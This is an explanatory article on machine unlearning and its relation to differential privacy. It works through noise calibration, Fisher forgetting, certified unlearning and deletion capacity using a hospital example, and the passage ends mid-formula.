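# Noise-based approximate unlearning as a weak form of differential privacy

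## What differential privacy and approximate unlearning each promise

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular records' influence from a trained machine-learning model, usually at one person's request. Suppose a hospital trained a model on the records of 10,000 patients, and one patient asks the hospital to delete hers. The hospital can easily delete her row from its database, but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, still depend on it. Models can also reproduce records they were trained on. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes the case of Scatter Lab, a South Korean company that trained a chatbot on people's private messages. The company had tried to remove identifying details, but the chatbot still repeated memorised conversations to its users.

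A hospital can fully remove the influence of a patient's record by retraining the model from scratch without it, but doing so after every request would be expensive. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training a modern model takes weeks of computing and resources worth millions.

Researchers therefore look for updates that take less computation than retraining but give a result close to it. Many of these updates add random noise to the weights to hide any remaining traces of the deleted data. Differential privacy (DP), an older standard of data protection, also relies mainly on noise to hide each person's contribution. In 2019, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto called the condition that noisy unlearning updates should meet "a generalized and weaker form of Differential Privacy". Testing that description requires exact definitions of both guarantees.

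### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the training records that someone has asked to remove, and the retained data are the training records that remain. Training usually involves chance, such as random starting weights, so two runs on the same retained data give different models. The target for unlearning is therefore the retraining reference, which is the probability distribution over the models that the reference procedure could produce from the retained data alone.

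*Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines unlearning as exact if and only if the updated model has the same distribution as the retrained one. Full retraining meets this definition trivially, but some training methods are structured so that exact unlearning takes less computation. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes SISA, which splits the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model whose part held it, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation. Sekhari and colleagues point out that a simple average needs no retraining, because one can subtract the deleted record and rescale. If the 10,000 patients have a mean age of 40 and a 90-year-old leaves, the new mean is (400,000 − 90)/9,999, or about 39.995, the same as if it were recalculated from the remaining records.

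A large neural network doesn't allow such subtraction. Approximate unlearning instead aims for a model whose distribution is close to the retraining reference. Certified unlearning has a proven bound on the distance between the two. Heuristic unlearning has no such bound, and Liu lists methods such as running training in reverse on the forget set, resetting some layers and retraining them on the retained data, or adding noise to the weights. Both kinds of method can use noise, so adding noise doesn't by itself make a method certified. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that every unlearning algorithm should come with verifiable claims about what it removed, and that empirical results alone are not enough where privacy is at stake.

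The definitions measure closeness between distributions rather than between weights because two models with nearly equal weights can still differ in a way that reveals a deleted record. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear model in which each training record has a feature to itself. If training starts from zero, the weight on that feature moves away from zero if and only if the record is present. An update that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings the model very near the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the record was there. If the updated and retrained models both carry random noise much larger than 0.001, a weight slightly off zero is hardly evidence that the record was used.

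### Indistinguishability, read as odds

Both guarantees rest on one relation between distributions. Let P and Q be two distributions over possible models. They are (epsilon, delta)-indistinguishable, written P ≈ Q from here on, if for every set W of possible models

P(W) ≤ e^ε · Q(W) + δ, and Q(W) ≤ e^ε · P(W) + δ.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the relation in its strict form, with delta equal to zero.

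Epsilon limits how much an observer can learn about whether a model came from P or from Q. When delta is zero, the definition keeps the ratio of the model's probability under P to its probability under Q between e^−ε and e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the model equal the odds before multiplied by that ratio. With epsilon at 1, even odds can become at most 2.718 to 1, a confidence of 2.718/3.718, or about 73%. The same arithmetic gives the other values below.

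| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | Highest confidence from a 50% start | Highest confidence from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

When ε is 0.1, the observer gains almost nothing. Lecture slides from Columbia University explain this value as a promise that agreeing to the use of one's data raises the privacy risk by no more than 11%. When ε is 10, the limit is too loose to matter in practice, since even an observer who began with a faint suspicion may end up nearly certain. Fioretto and colleagues stress that these upper limits hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the method. A real attack may reveal much less.

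Delta is an allowance for exceptions, and it has to be very small. Fioretto and colleagues recommend a value far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, and an example from Dwork and colleagues shows why. If the hospital picked one patient at random and published that patient's full record, swapping one patient's record for another's would change the output only with probability 1/n. The scheme would therefore satisfy differential privacy with epsilon at 0 and delta at 1/n, even though it exposes a patient every time.

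### The two guarantees side by side

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe DP as a data holder's promise to each person in the data that taking part will not affect them. Their example is a smoker in a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. Under DP, this harm is not a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached the same finding without him. The guarantee covers only the difference that his own record makes. Dwork and Roth add that DP is a definition, which many algorithms can satisfy. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use such algorithms, and the American standards agency NIST has issued guidelines for evaluating vendors' claims about them.

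Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if M(S) ≈ M(S′) for every pair of neighbours S and S′.

In certified unlearning, R is the retained data, F is the forget set, A is the training procedure and U is the update. The hospital first trained on all the data, which gave A(R ∪ F), and then applied U to remove F. The update is certified if its result is indistinguishable from A(R) for every R and every F of at most m records. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) states both guarantees using the same relation, ≈, which makes them easy to compare.

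| | Differential privacy | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | M(S) ≈ M(S′) | U(A(R ∪ F), F) ≈ A(R) |
| Procedures | The same procedure on both sides | The update on one side, the reference on the other |
| Data | Any two neighbouring datasets | The same retained data on both sides |
| What the observer tries to guess | Was this record in the training data? | Did this model once depend on the forget set, or did it never? |

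The first of the two guesses, deciding from a model whether a given record was in its training data, is called membership inference. Guo and colleagues expect a certificate to defeat membership inference too, but only for the deleted records. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) makes the same distinction in terms of purpose, describing DP as preventing leakage about any of the training data and unlearning as removing the influence of specific points.

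A technical difference follows from the second row of the table. DP needs only one inequality, because it must hold for every pair of neighbours, and swapping S and S′ gives the other. In unlearning, the two sides come from different procedures, so the second inequality is a separate requirement. Guo and colleagues state both. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) states only the first, which stops the update from producing models that retraining would almost never produce, but still allows retraining to sometimes produce models that the update never would. Two certificates with the same epsilon and delta may therefore give slightly different guarantees.

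Definitions also differ in what they use as the reference. Guo and colleagues use the training procedure itself, run on the retained data. Sekhari and colleagues use the unlearning procedure, run on a model trained on the retained data but with an empty deletion request, so that the condition becomes U(A(R ∪ F), F) ≈ U(A(R), ∅). To see why this matters, suppose the update to the mean age of the hospital's patients publishes 39.995 plus random noise. If the reference publishes exactly 39.995, an observer can easily tell the two apart, because any other number has probability zero under the reference. The reference therefore needs noise too. With the training procedure as reference, the noise has to be added during training, which makes the first model less accurate even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this because their noise is added only when the unlearning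 procedure runs. Both references depend only on the retained data, so either can reasonably stand for a model that was never trained on the deleted record.

### Sensitivity, noise and groups

How much noise does indistinguishability take? The answer depends on how far the output can move when records change, a quantity called sensitivity. Global sensitivity is the largest such movement over all possible datasets. (For unlearning, Heinzler and colleagues propose a narrower measure, retain sensitivity, which holds the retained data fixed.)

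Fioretto and colleagues work the sensitivity out for a mean age. With 10,000 people and ages between 0 and 100, one person can move the mean by at most 100/10,000, or 0.01 years. The standard way to hide a movement of this size is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds noise from a bell curve whose standard deviation, sigma, is

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

If epsilon is 1 and delta is one in a million, the square root is about 5.3, so sigma is about 0.053 years, or 19 days. The hospital can publish its patients' mean age with an error of a few weeks while hiding whether any one patient is in the data. Halving epsilon doubles the noise. Delta affects the noise far less because it appears inside a logarithm.

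Two bell curves of equal width show why the formula works. Their centres lie 0.01 years apart, one for the data with the patient and one for the data without her. Where the curves overlap heavily, an output is almost as likely under one as under the other. The privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, also follows a bell curve, with a mean of about 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.19 in this example. It exceeds 1 only when the noise lands more than five standard deviations from its mean, which happens about once in ten million draws, and delta covers those cases. The formula holds for epsilon up to 1. For larger values, Fioretto and colleagues refer to an exact condition that Balle and Wang derived in 2018.

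This argument also applies to unlearning, because it concerns only two bell curves and the distance between their centres. In unlearning, the centres are the updated model and the retrained model before noise is added to either. The same formula then gives a certificate if someone can prove a bound on that distance.

Two further properties of DP come up often in the unlearning literature. The first is immunity to post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is just as private. This holds because any set of final results corresponds to some set W of outputs that lead to it, and the definition already covers every W. The same reasoning applies to unlearning. Guo and colleagues compare the updated and retrained models themselves, while Mercuri and colleagues compare the two models' predictions on a given input. Because predictions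 are computed from the model, a certificate for the model also covers its predictions.

The other property is group privacy, which extends a guarantee for one record to several. If two datasets differ in m records, changing one record at a time turns the first into the second in m steps. Under pure epsilon-DP, where delta is zero, each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so m steps multiply it by at most e^(mε), and the bound for m records is mε. If delta is positive, it also grows with m, because each step adds its own delta and later steps magnify what has already been added.

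The guarantee weakens quickly as the group of patients grows. With epsilon at 0.1, an observer who starts from even odds about any single patient can reach at most 52.5% confidence. For ten patients together, the bound rises to an epsilon of 1 and the maximum confidence to 73%. For a hundred, it rises to an epsilon of 10, which hardly limits the observer. The hospital could instead keep epsilon at 1 for a hundred patients by adding more noise. A hundred patients can move the mean age by a year, so sigma would have to grow from 19 days to 5.3 years.

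## The original argument: put noise where the retained data do not constrain the model

A mean age is a single number, so the hospital only has to decide how much noise to add to it. A neural network has thousands or millions of weights, and there the hospital can also choose where the noise goes. Nudging the weights in one direction may ruin the predictions, while an equal nudge in another direction hardly changes them. (A direction here is any fixed combination of changes to the weights.)

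Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, built an unlearning method on this difference. They reasoned that an update has to hide only the forget set, and that traces of the forget set lie mostly in directions that the retained data barely constrain. Adding noise in those directions should therefore hide the forget set with little loss of accuracy.

### What the update has to hide

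Golatkar and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and can compute anything from them. They call any such computation a readout function. Examples are the model's error on the forget set, its confidence in its answers, and the number of training rounds needed to relearn the deleted records. An update succeeds when no readout function gives different results on the updated model than on a model trained without the forget set.

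This requires more than changing the model's answers. If the operator of a digit classifier has to remove the number 9 and simply deletes the output for it, the classifier's inner weights still hold what it learned from pictures of nines. But the definition requires removing only information beyond what the retained data provide. Anyone can guess that a photograph deleted from a collection of faces showed two eyes, because the retained photographs show as much, so that guess doesn't count as a leak.

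If the distribution of updated weights is close to the reference, immunity to post-processing guarantees that the output of any readout function is close too, so we don't need to list those functions in advance. The reference may also receive an update, such as added noise, provided that this update doesn't use the forget set. Without that condition, an update that did nothing would satisfy the definition, because the reference could discard its weights and retrain on all the data, which would match the original model exactly.

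Golatkar and colleagues call this condition weaker than DP because the hospital has to hide only the patients who asked for deletion, and can do so after training instead of training in a special way. A follow-up paper, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), describes DP as "a much stronger requirement than forgetting" and adds that enforcing it often makes deep networks much less accurate.

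### The price of forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues measure the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P be the distribution of updated models and Q the reference distribution. Then

KL(P‖Q) = the average of ln(P(w)/Q(w)) over models w drawn from P.

The logarithm is the privacy loss from the mean-age example, where it averaged about 0.02. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) likewise treats the KL divergence as the expected privacy loss. The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero only when P and Q are identical.

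Enough noise will push the KL divergence as low as anyone likes, but it will also make the model useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum that they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

average of L_R(w) after the update + λ · KL(P‖Q).

L_R is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on the retained data. Lambda sets how much extra loss the hospital will accept for each nat of forgetting.

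Computing this KL divergence directly would require knowing how training could have turned out under every random seed, with and without the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues instead compute a divergence for each seed, comparing the weights w from training on all the data with the weights w′ from training on the retained data. The average of these divergences is never smaller than the true one, because an attacker who knows the seed can tell the models apart at least as well as one who doesn't.

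Now let the update move the weights from w to h(w) and then add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, a matrix that sets the noise variance in each direction. If the reference adds the same kind of noise to w′, the comparison is again between two bell curves of equal width, and

KL(P‖Q) ≤ the average over seeds of ½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′).

If the two centres are a distance g apart in some direction and the noise in that direction has variance s, that direction adds g²/(2s) to the bound. The hospital can lower the bound by moving the weights closer to w′, or by adding noise in the directions where the gap is large.

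The noise also raises the retained loss. Near its minimum, this loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and the matrix of its second derivatives, B, gives the curvature in each direction. In a direction with curvature b, noise of variance s raises the average loss by ½bs. The effect of any slope cancels out on average, since the noise moves the model uphill as often as downhill.

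For a single direction, the hospital therefore has to minimise ½bs + λg²/(2s). More noise increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives b = λg²/s², so the best variance is s = g√(λ/b). The same calculation for all directions together gives the rule

ΣBΣ = λΣ_h,

where Σ_h is the covariance of the error h(w) − w′. If that error is equally large in every direction, Σ is proportional to B^(−1/2), and a direction with 100 times the curvature gets a tenth of the noise variance.

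### Why the traces should lie in the flat directions

The original weights sit where the pull of the forget set and the pull of the retained data cancel. Once the forget set is gone, the weights move until the slope of the retained loss is zero. If the loss is quadratic, the distance they move in each direction is the slope divided by the curvature, so the whole shift is

w′ − w = B⁻¹ × (gradient of the forget set's loss at w).

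This change to the weights is a Newton step. A gradient of a given size moves the weights far in a flat direction but only slightly in a steep one, so most of the difference between the original and retrained models lies in the flat directions.

Golatkar and colleagues found signs of this in small image networks. They trained two networks from the same seed, one with pictures of the digit 5 and one without. Some filters (the units that detect visual patterns) had specialised in fives and differed between the networks, while others were identical. In another experiment, the loss on the retained data stayed almost flat along the straight line from the original weights to the retrained ones. So there is at least one direction in which noise can hide the difference between the two sets of weights without raising that loss much.

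Suppose a model has only two directions, and the retained data have curvature 100 in the steep one and 1 in the flat one. If the forget set's gradient is (1, 1), the shift is (1/100, 1), or (0.01, 1). The hospital adds noise without correcting the weights for this shift, so the noise has to cover all of it.

| Noise variance (steep, flat) | How the variance was chosen | KL divergence (nats) | Added retained loss |
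|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Equal in both directions | 0.50 | 50.5 |
| (0.1, 1) | Rule for an error of equal size in all directions | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| (0.01, 1) | One divided by the curvature | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| (0.001, 1) | Rule fitted to the actual shift | 0.55 | 0.55 |

For the second row, the KL divergence is ½(0.01²/0.1 + 1²/1) = 0.5005, and the expected increase in loss on the retained data is ½(100 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) = 5.5. Shaping the noise by the curvature cuts this increase by a factor of nine without noticeably weakening the forgetting. Fitting the noise to the actual shift cuts it by another factor of ten and raises the KL divergence by 0.05 nats.

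The rule in the second row assumes that the error is the same size in every direction. That is a reasonable guess for the error left after a Newton step, but no such step is taken here. The gap is therefore the full shift, which is 100 times smaller in the steep direction than in the flat one. The rule adds far more noise in the steep direction than this gap requires, and that noise accounts for 5 of the 5.5 units of added loss.

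At 0.50 nats, the two bell curves in the flat direction each have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 1 apart. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) expresses certificates in terms of how hard it is to tell such curves apart. By its formula, an attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate will still detect the deleted data 26% of the time. Starting from even odds, the attacker's best guess is right 69% of the time.

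### Do forgotten records really leave the steep directions alone?

The Newton formula makes the shift small in steep directions, but not zero. If the hospital cut the noise variance in the steep direction to 0.000001 to keep the loss low, the gap of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations wide and the KL divergence would rise to about 50. An attacker could then detect the gap by looking in that direction.

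The shift can also be large in a direction that the retained data constrain, if the forget set's gradient is large enough there. With a gradient of (100, 1) instead of (1, 1), the shift becomes (1, 1), and the noise from the second row of the table leaves 5.5 nats instead of 0.50. Reducing this to 0.55 takes ten times the variance in both directions, and that noise adds 55 units of loss. The argument therefore depends on the directions in which the forgotten records have large gradients, and the algebra can't determine those for real networks.

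Later work on memorisation gives the argument some support. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) explain why memorised records should end up in flat directions. The loss on a single memorised record is sharply curved, but in a direction specific to that record. Averaged over many records, the loss looks flat in these directions and stays curved in the directions that many records share. They tested this on OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by removing low-curvature components from three of its layers. Before the edit, the model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and afterwards it reproduced 3.4%.

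The edit also damaged other abilities. The model kept 95–106% of its scores on logical reasoning, but only 66–74% on mathematics and 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, such as which person runs which company, where it dropped by 78%. This is a problem for the claim that noise in flat directions does little harm. The curvature B is an average over the retained data, so it can be low in a direction that matters greatly to a few records. Suppose one retained patient has a disease that nobody else in the data has. The direction that encodes her diagnosis gets its curvature from one record in 10,000, so it looks flat and receives a lot of noise. The model may then get her diagnosis wrong, even though the average retained loss hardly changes.

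Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found that where the traces lie depends on the layer and the kind of record. To the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which a network can only memorise. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the steepest directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored more directions, so no choice of directions could separate the two.

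Bernstein and colleagues also trained a network on real photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. In its first layer, wrongly and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across all directions, from the steepest to the flattest. Across the whole network, the steep directions favoured the true labels only when curvature was measured on correctly labelled images alone. Unlearning resembles this more favourable case, because Golatkar and colleagues measure curvature only on the retained data. But the record of a patient who asks for deletion usually supports the same patterns as everyone else's, so we can learn little about her case from experiments with random images. Bernstein and colleagues also distinguish their procedure from unlearning, because it can't pick out individual records.

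### An average in place of a worst case

DP limits the privacy loss for all outputs except a share of roughly delta. A KL divergence bound limits only the average loss, so rare outputs can still have a very large loss. Suppose an update fails once in 1,000 runs and is a million times more likely than retraining to produce the failed models. Anyone who sees a failed model can be practically certain that the hospital once used the deleted record. The KL divergence can still be as low as 0.013 nats, less than in the mean-age example. With delta at one in a million, indistinguishability would need an epsilon of almost 14.

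Gaussian noise avoids failures this extreme because the shape of the bell curve fixes how often large privacy losses occur. A KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width can therefore be converted into epsilon and delta. In the two-direction example, a divergence of 0.50 nats gives a delta of about 0.13 at an epsilon of 1, which is poor because delta should be closer to one in a million.

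Researchers have studied the KL divergence as a privacy standard in itself. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) defines a version of DP in which the KL divergence must stay below epsilon for every pair of neighbouring datasets. This version keeps DP's worst case over datasets and averages only over outputs. *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms* (2016) also averages over the people in the data. *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (2014) shows that KL-based privacy can allow more accurate estimates than DP, but it describes only DP as giving "privacy in hindsight", which means that each person stays relatively safe even after the output is known.

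The 2019 condition is weaker than DP in two respects. It protects only the chosen records, and even for those records it replaces a limit on nearly every outcome with a limit on the average. These two relaxations are independent. Certified unlearning, as defined by Guo and colleagues, also protects only the chosen records, but it uses epsilon and delta as DP does.

### Fisher forgetting and the missing step

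In a deep network the Hessian B is too large to compute, and some of its curvatures may be negative, which would make the noise formula meaningless. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Its curvatures are never negative, and for some models, such as logistic regression, it equals the Hessian. The full Fisher matrix is also too large to store, so they keep only its diagonal, which has one number per weight.

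The diagonal approximation was too crude for the Newton step but good enough for shaping the noise. They therefore dropped the step, set h(w) = w and relied on noise alone, a method known as Fisher forgetting. In their experiments, noise with variance inversely proportional to the Fisher information worked better than the B^(−1/2) rule. The two-direction example suggests that this is because, without the Newton step, the B^(−1/2) rule puts too much noise in steep directions, and dividing by the full curvature (the third row of the table) corrects part of the excess.

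Without the step, the method works only if the original and retrained weights are already close. Golatkar and colleagues justified assuming that they are by the stability of training, the idea that changing a few records changes the result only a little. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how stable training is by copying a network partway through, changing one copy slightly and training both identically. Early in training, changing a single weight made the two copies diverge. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although their stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

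Golatkar and colleagues started from pre-trained networks and acknowledged that their bound doesn't cover the pre-training data. If a hospital instead trained its network from scratch on patient records, the two runs could end far apart, which would make the seed-by-seed bound very loose. That wouldn't prove that the update had failed, because the distributions over all seeds might still be similar, but the hospital would have no useful bound.

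In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They pre-trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a related set of photographs, and then used Fisher forgetting to remove 100 images of one class.

| | Original model | Retrained model | After Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 14.4% | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| Error on the 100 forgotten images | 0% | 19.3% | 23.3% |
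| Error on the retained images | 0% | 0% | 8.0% |

On the forgotten images, the updated model made about as many errors as the retrained one. Simpler methods, such as further training on the retained data or training on random labels for the forget set, left their error on these images at 0%. But the noise raised the test error by about five percentage points over retraining, and the model misclassified 8% of the retained images. Fisher forgetting can also be slower than retraining. In the benchmark of *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), it took more than twice as long when the forget set was 100 images from one class.

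The method also gives an upper bound on the information left in the weights, but in this experiment the bound was 33,400 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything. By Pinsker's inequality, an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly with probability at most ½ + ½√(KL/2). This limit reaches 100% at 2 nats, and the bound is almost 17,000 times that. If all 33,400 nats came from the distance between two bell curves, their centres would be about 258 standard deviations apart.

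A high upper bound allows for that much remaining information but doesn't prove it. Golatkar and colleagues also computed the bound from a single random seed, although their result calls for an average over seeds. The formula needs the weights of the retrained model, so a hospital could evaluate it only after doing the retraining it wanted to avoid. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) accordingly classes this kind of scrubbing as heuristic.

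The same 2019 work contains a much better result, with less than 1 nat of information remaining. By Pinsker's inequality, that limits an attacker who starts from even odds to 85% accuracy. The task was a toy logistic regression on a few clusters of points, with one cluster to forget. The model had so few weights that Golatkar and colleagues could train it 100 times with different seeds and look at the distributions directly. They also used the full update, which shifts the weights and then adds noise. The result therefore supports combining the shift with noise, but it provides little evidence about Fisher forgetting, which adds noise without the shift.

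### Moving the weights before adding noise

In their 2020 follow-up, Golatkar and colleagues traced the high error of Fisher forgetting to the distance between the original and retrained weights. Hiding that distance took so much noise that it also erased what the network had learned from the retained data. Their new method first moves the weights towards the retrained model, then adds noise only to hide the distance that remains.

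In the two-direction example, suppose the step covers 90% of the shift, which leaves a gap of (0.001, 0.1). The KL divergence depends on the squared gap divided by the variance, so the hospital can cut both variances in the last row of the table by a factor of 100 and keep the KL divergence at 0.55. The added loss then falls from 0.55 to 0.0055.

A Newton step doesn't work well for this in large networks. These networks usually have more weights than the training data can determine, so many different settings of the weights give the same outputs. The Hessian is zero along the directions between these settings, so it can't be inverted to predict which of them retraining would reach. Golatkar and colleagues instead approximate the network as a linear function of its weights near the pre-trained values. This lets them calculate where training would end with and without the forget set, and they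 use the difference as the step.

The original argument is clearest in this linear approximation when the network has enough weights to fit every record exactly. Such a network fits the retained records whether or not the forget set is present, so the shift between the two solutions leaves every retained output unchanged and lies entirely in directions that the retained data don't constrain. Noise in those directions doesn't change the outputs on retained records either. It can still harm predictions for new patients, which may depend on those directions and which the retained loss doesn't measure. The linear approximation describes real networks only roughly. It tended to underestimate the actual shift, and Golatkar and colleagues had to rescale the step to correct for this.

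They tested the method by removing 25 images from training sets of 500. The resulting model's errors on forgotten, retained and test images were close to those of a retrained model, and so was the success rate of a simple membership inference attack. Fisher forgetting had a much higher error on retained images for the same degree of forgetting. The experiments were small because the method requires a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of retained images. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) reached large image tasks by replacing the network with a linear approximation from the start and assuming that a core part of the training data will never need deleting.

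The 2020 follow-up also considers a weaker attacker, who can send the model inputs and see its outputs but can't inspect its weights. Two networks with identical outputs may still have different weights, and that difference can reveal the forget set only to someone who can see the weights. The bound for the weaker attacker grows with the number of queries instead of the number of weights, and in the experiments it was orders of magnitude lower at the same accuracy. The bound is still an average. Images from the forget set revealed more than other images, and an attacker might design inputs that reveal even more.

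The step still lacked a proven bound on the error it leaves behind. Guo and colleagues proved one for models with convex losses, where a Newton step followed by noise meets the conditions for certified unlearning.

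## Why differential privacy implies unlearning but unlearning does not imply differential privacy

DP and certified unlearning both require two distributions to be indistinguishable. A proof of DP is also a proof of unlearning, but the reverse is not true. If a hospital trains its model privately enough, it can leave the model unchanged when patients ask for deletion. But even perfect deletion does not guarantee that the model it publishes has any privacy.

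### Private training covers deletions in advance

Suppose the training procedure A is differentially private for groups of size m. This means that A(S) ≈ A(S′) whenever one dataset results from the other by removing at most m records. Now let U be an update that does nothing. When the patients in F ask for deletion, the hospital keeps the model A(R ∪ F). Since R ∪ F and R differ only in the records of F,

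U(A(R ∪ F), F) = A(R ∪ F) ≈ A(R).

This is the definition of certified unlearning, with the same epsilon and delta. The reference that Sekhari and colleagues use, U(A(R), ∅), is also A(R) when U does nothing.

The hospital avoids work at deletion time by adding more noise during training. To cover 100 deletions with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, group privacy requires an epsilon of 0.01 for each patient. In the mean-age example, hiding 100 patients took noise of 5.3 years, whereas a hospital that waits for their deletion requests can subtract their ages and add no noise. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, call the DP approach overly conservative because it has to hide every possible deletion before anyone knows which ones will happen. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential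 Privacy*, don't recommend it to institutions that only need unlearning. They see the easier deletions as an added benefit for institutions that need DP anyway and have already accepted the loss of accuracy.

### Perfect deletion without privacy

A nearest-neighbour classifier diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar patient in its records and repeating that patient's diagnosis. The model is the table of records. If the hospital deletes a patient's row, the result is exactly the table it would have built without that patient, so the unlearning guarantee holds with epsilon and delta both zero.

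But anyone who opens the model can read the record of every patient still in it, so the model is far from differentially private. Let W be the set of tables that contain a particular patient's row. A model trained with her record is in W with probability 1, and a model trained without it is in W with probability 0. The DP inequality then becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no ε can satisfy unless δ is 1.

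Few models allow such easy deletion, but the same point holds for any model that is retrained. Retraining on R produces the reference distribution itself, so its unlearning epsilon is zero even if the training procedure memorises everyone who stays. If Scatter Lab had removed one user's messages and retrained its chatbot from scratch, it would have achieved exact unlearning for her, but the chatbot could still have repeated other people's conversations.

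Unlearning does not imply differential privacy because an unlearning certificate restricts only the updated model, not the original model A(R ∪ F). The update often needs less noise than private training because the noise only has to cover the retain sensitivity.

### What a certificate hides about the deleted records

Certified unlearning does provide some privacy for the people who leave. Suppose an observer knows the retained data R and knows that one more patient was in the training data and has since been deleted. The observer wants to find out whether it was Anna or Ben. Let P₁ be the distribution of updated models if it was Anna, P₂ the distribution if it was Ben, and Q the retraining reference, which is the same in both cases. For any set W of models, the two certificates give

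P₁(W) ≤ e^ε · Q(W) + δ, and Q(W) ≤ e^ε · P₂(W) + δ.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

P₁(W) ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂(W) + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Swapping Anna and Ben gives the reverse bound, so the two updated models are (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable. Sarmasarkar and colleagues prove this for δ = 0, as a step in their method for auditing unlearning, and also state the general form. The argument uses both directions of the inequality in the definition, so it would fail for a definition like the one in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, which requires only the first.

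If epsilon is 1, an observer who initially considers Anna and Ben equally likely can become at most 88% confident in either. Delta rises from one in a million to 3.7 in a million. If epsilon is 10, delta grows by a factor of about 22,000, to 0.022, which is far too large. Sarmasarkar and colleagues warn that even a small delta can make the bound useless for their purpose.

This resembles DP because it compares two models that started from different data. But the datasets can differ only in records the hospital has since deleted, and the bound covers only the updated model. If the hospital also published the original model, that model may already have revealed whether Anna or Ben was in the data.

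### When the two guarantees coincide

Suppose the update receives only the trained model, with no forget set and no stored information about the training data. It must then treat every model in the same way, whoever has asked for deletion. Call this fixed operation g, which may include random noise. The condition of Sekhari and colleagues becomes

g(A(R ∪ F)) ≈ g(A(R)) for every R and every F of at most m records.

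This is differential privacy for groups of size m, applied to training followed by g. Under these assumptions, certified unlearning and group privacy are equivalent as long as the hospital publishes only the output of g.

Huang and Canonne studied how much unlearning is possible under such restrictions. Their theorem, as worded, assumes only that the update uses no side information, meaning no stored data other than the model itself, but the update may still see the forget set. This assumption is too weak to make unlearning imply differential privacy. For example, given the ages of the patients who leave, an update can compute the new mean age from just the published mean and the number of patients, yet the exact mean isn't differentially private. The proof in fact covers procedures that are private for groups of m. Regehr and colleagues describe the restricted setting more strictly, as using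 neither side information nor the forget set.

### How many deletions a model can absorb

Sekhari and colleagues measured the gap between the two guarantees by comparing how many deletions each allows before the model becomes too inaccurate. They defined deletion capacity as the largest number of records that can be deleted while the expected excess risk stays below α, even if an adversary chooses the records. Excess risk is the model's average loss on new patients minus the lowest average loss any weights could achieve.

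The results below mostly assume that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere and so has a single lowest point. They also assume a limit on its slope, so that no single record can pull too hard on the weights. For a model with d weights, Huang and Canonne showed that group-private training can then handle about

m = n · ε · √α / √(d · ln(1/δ))

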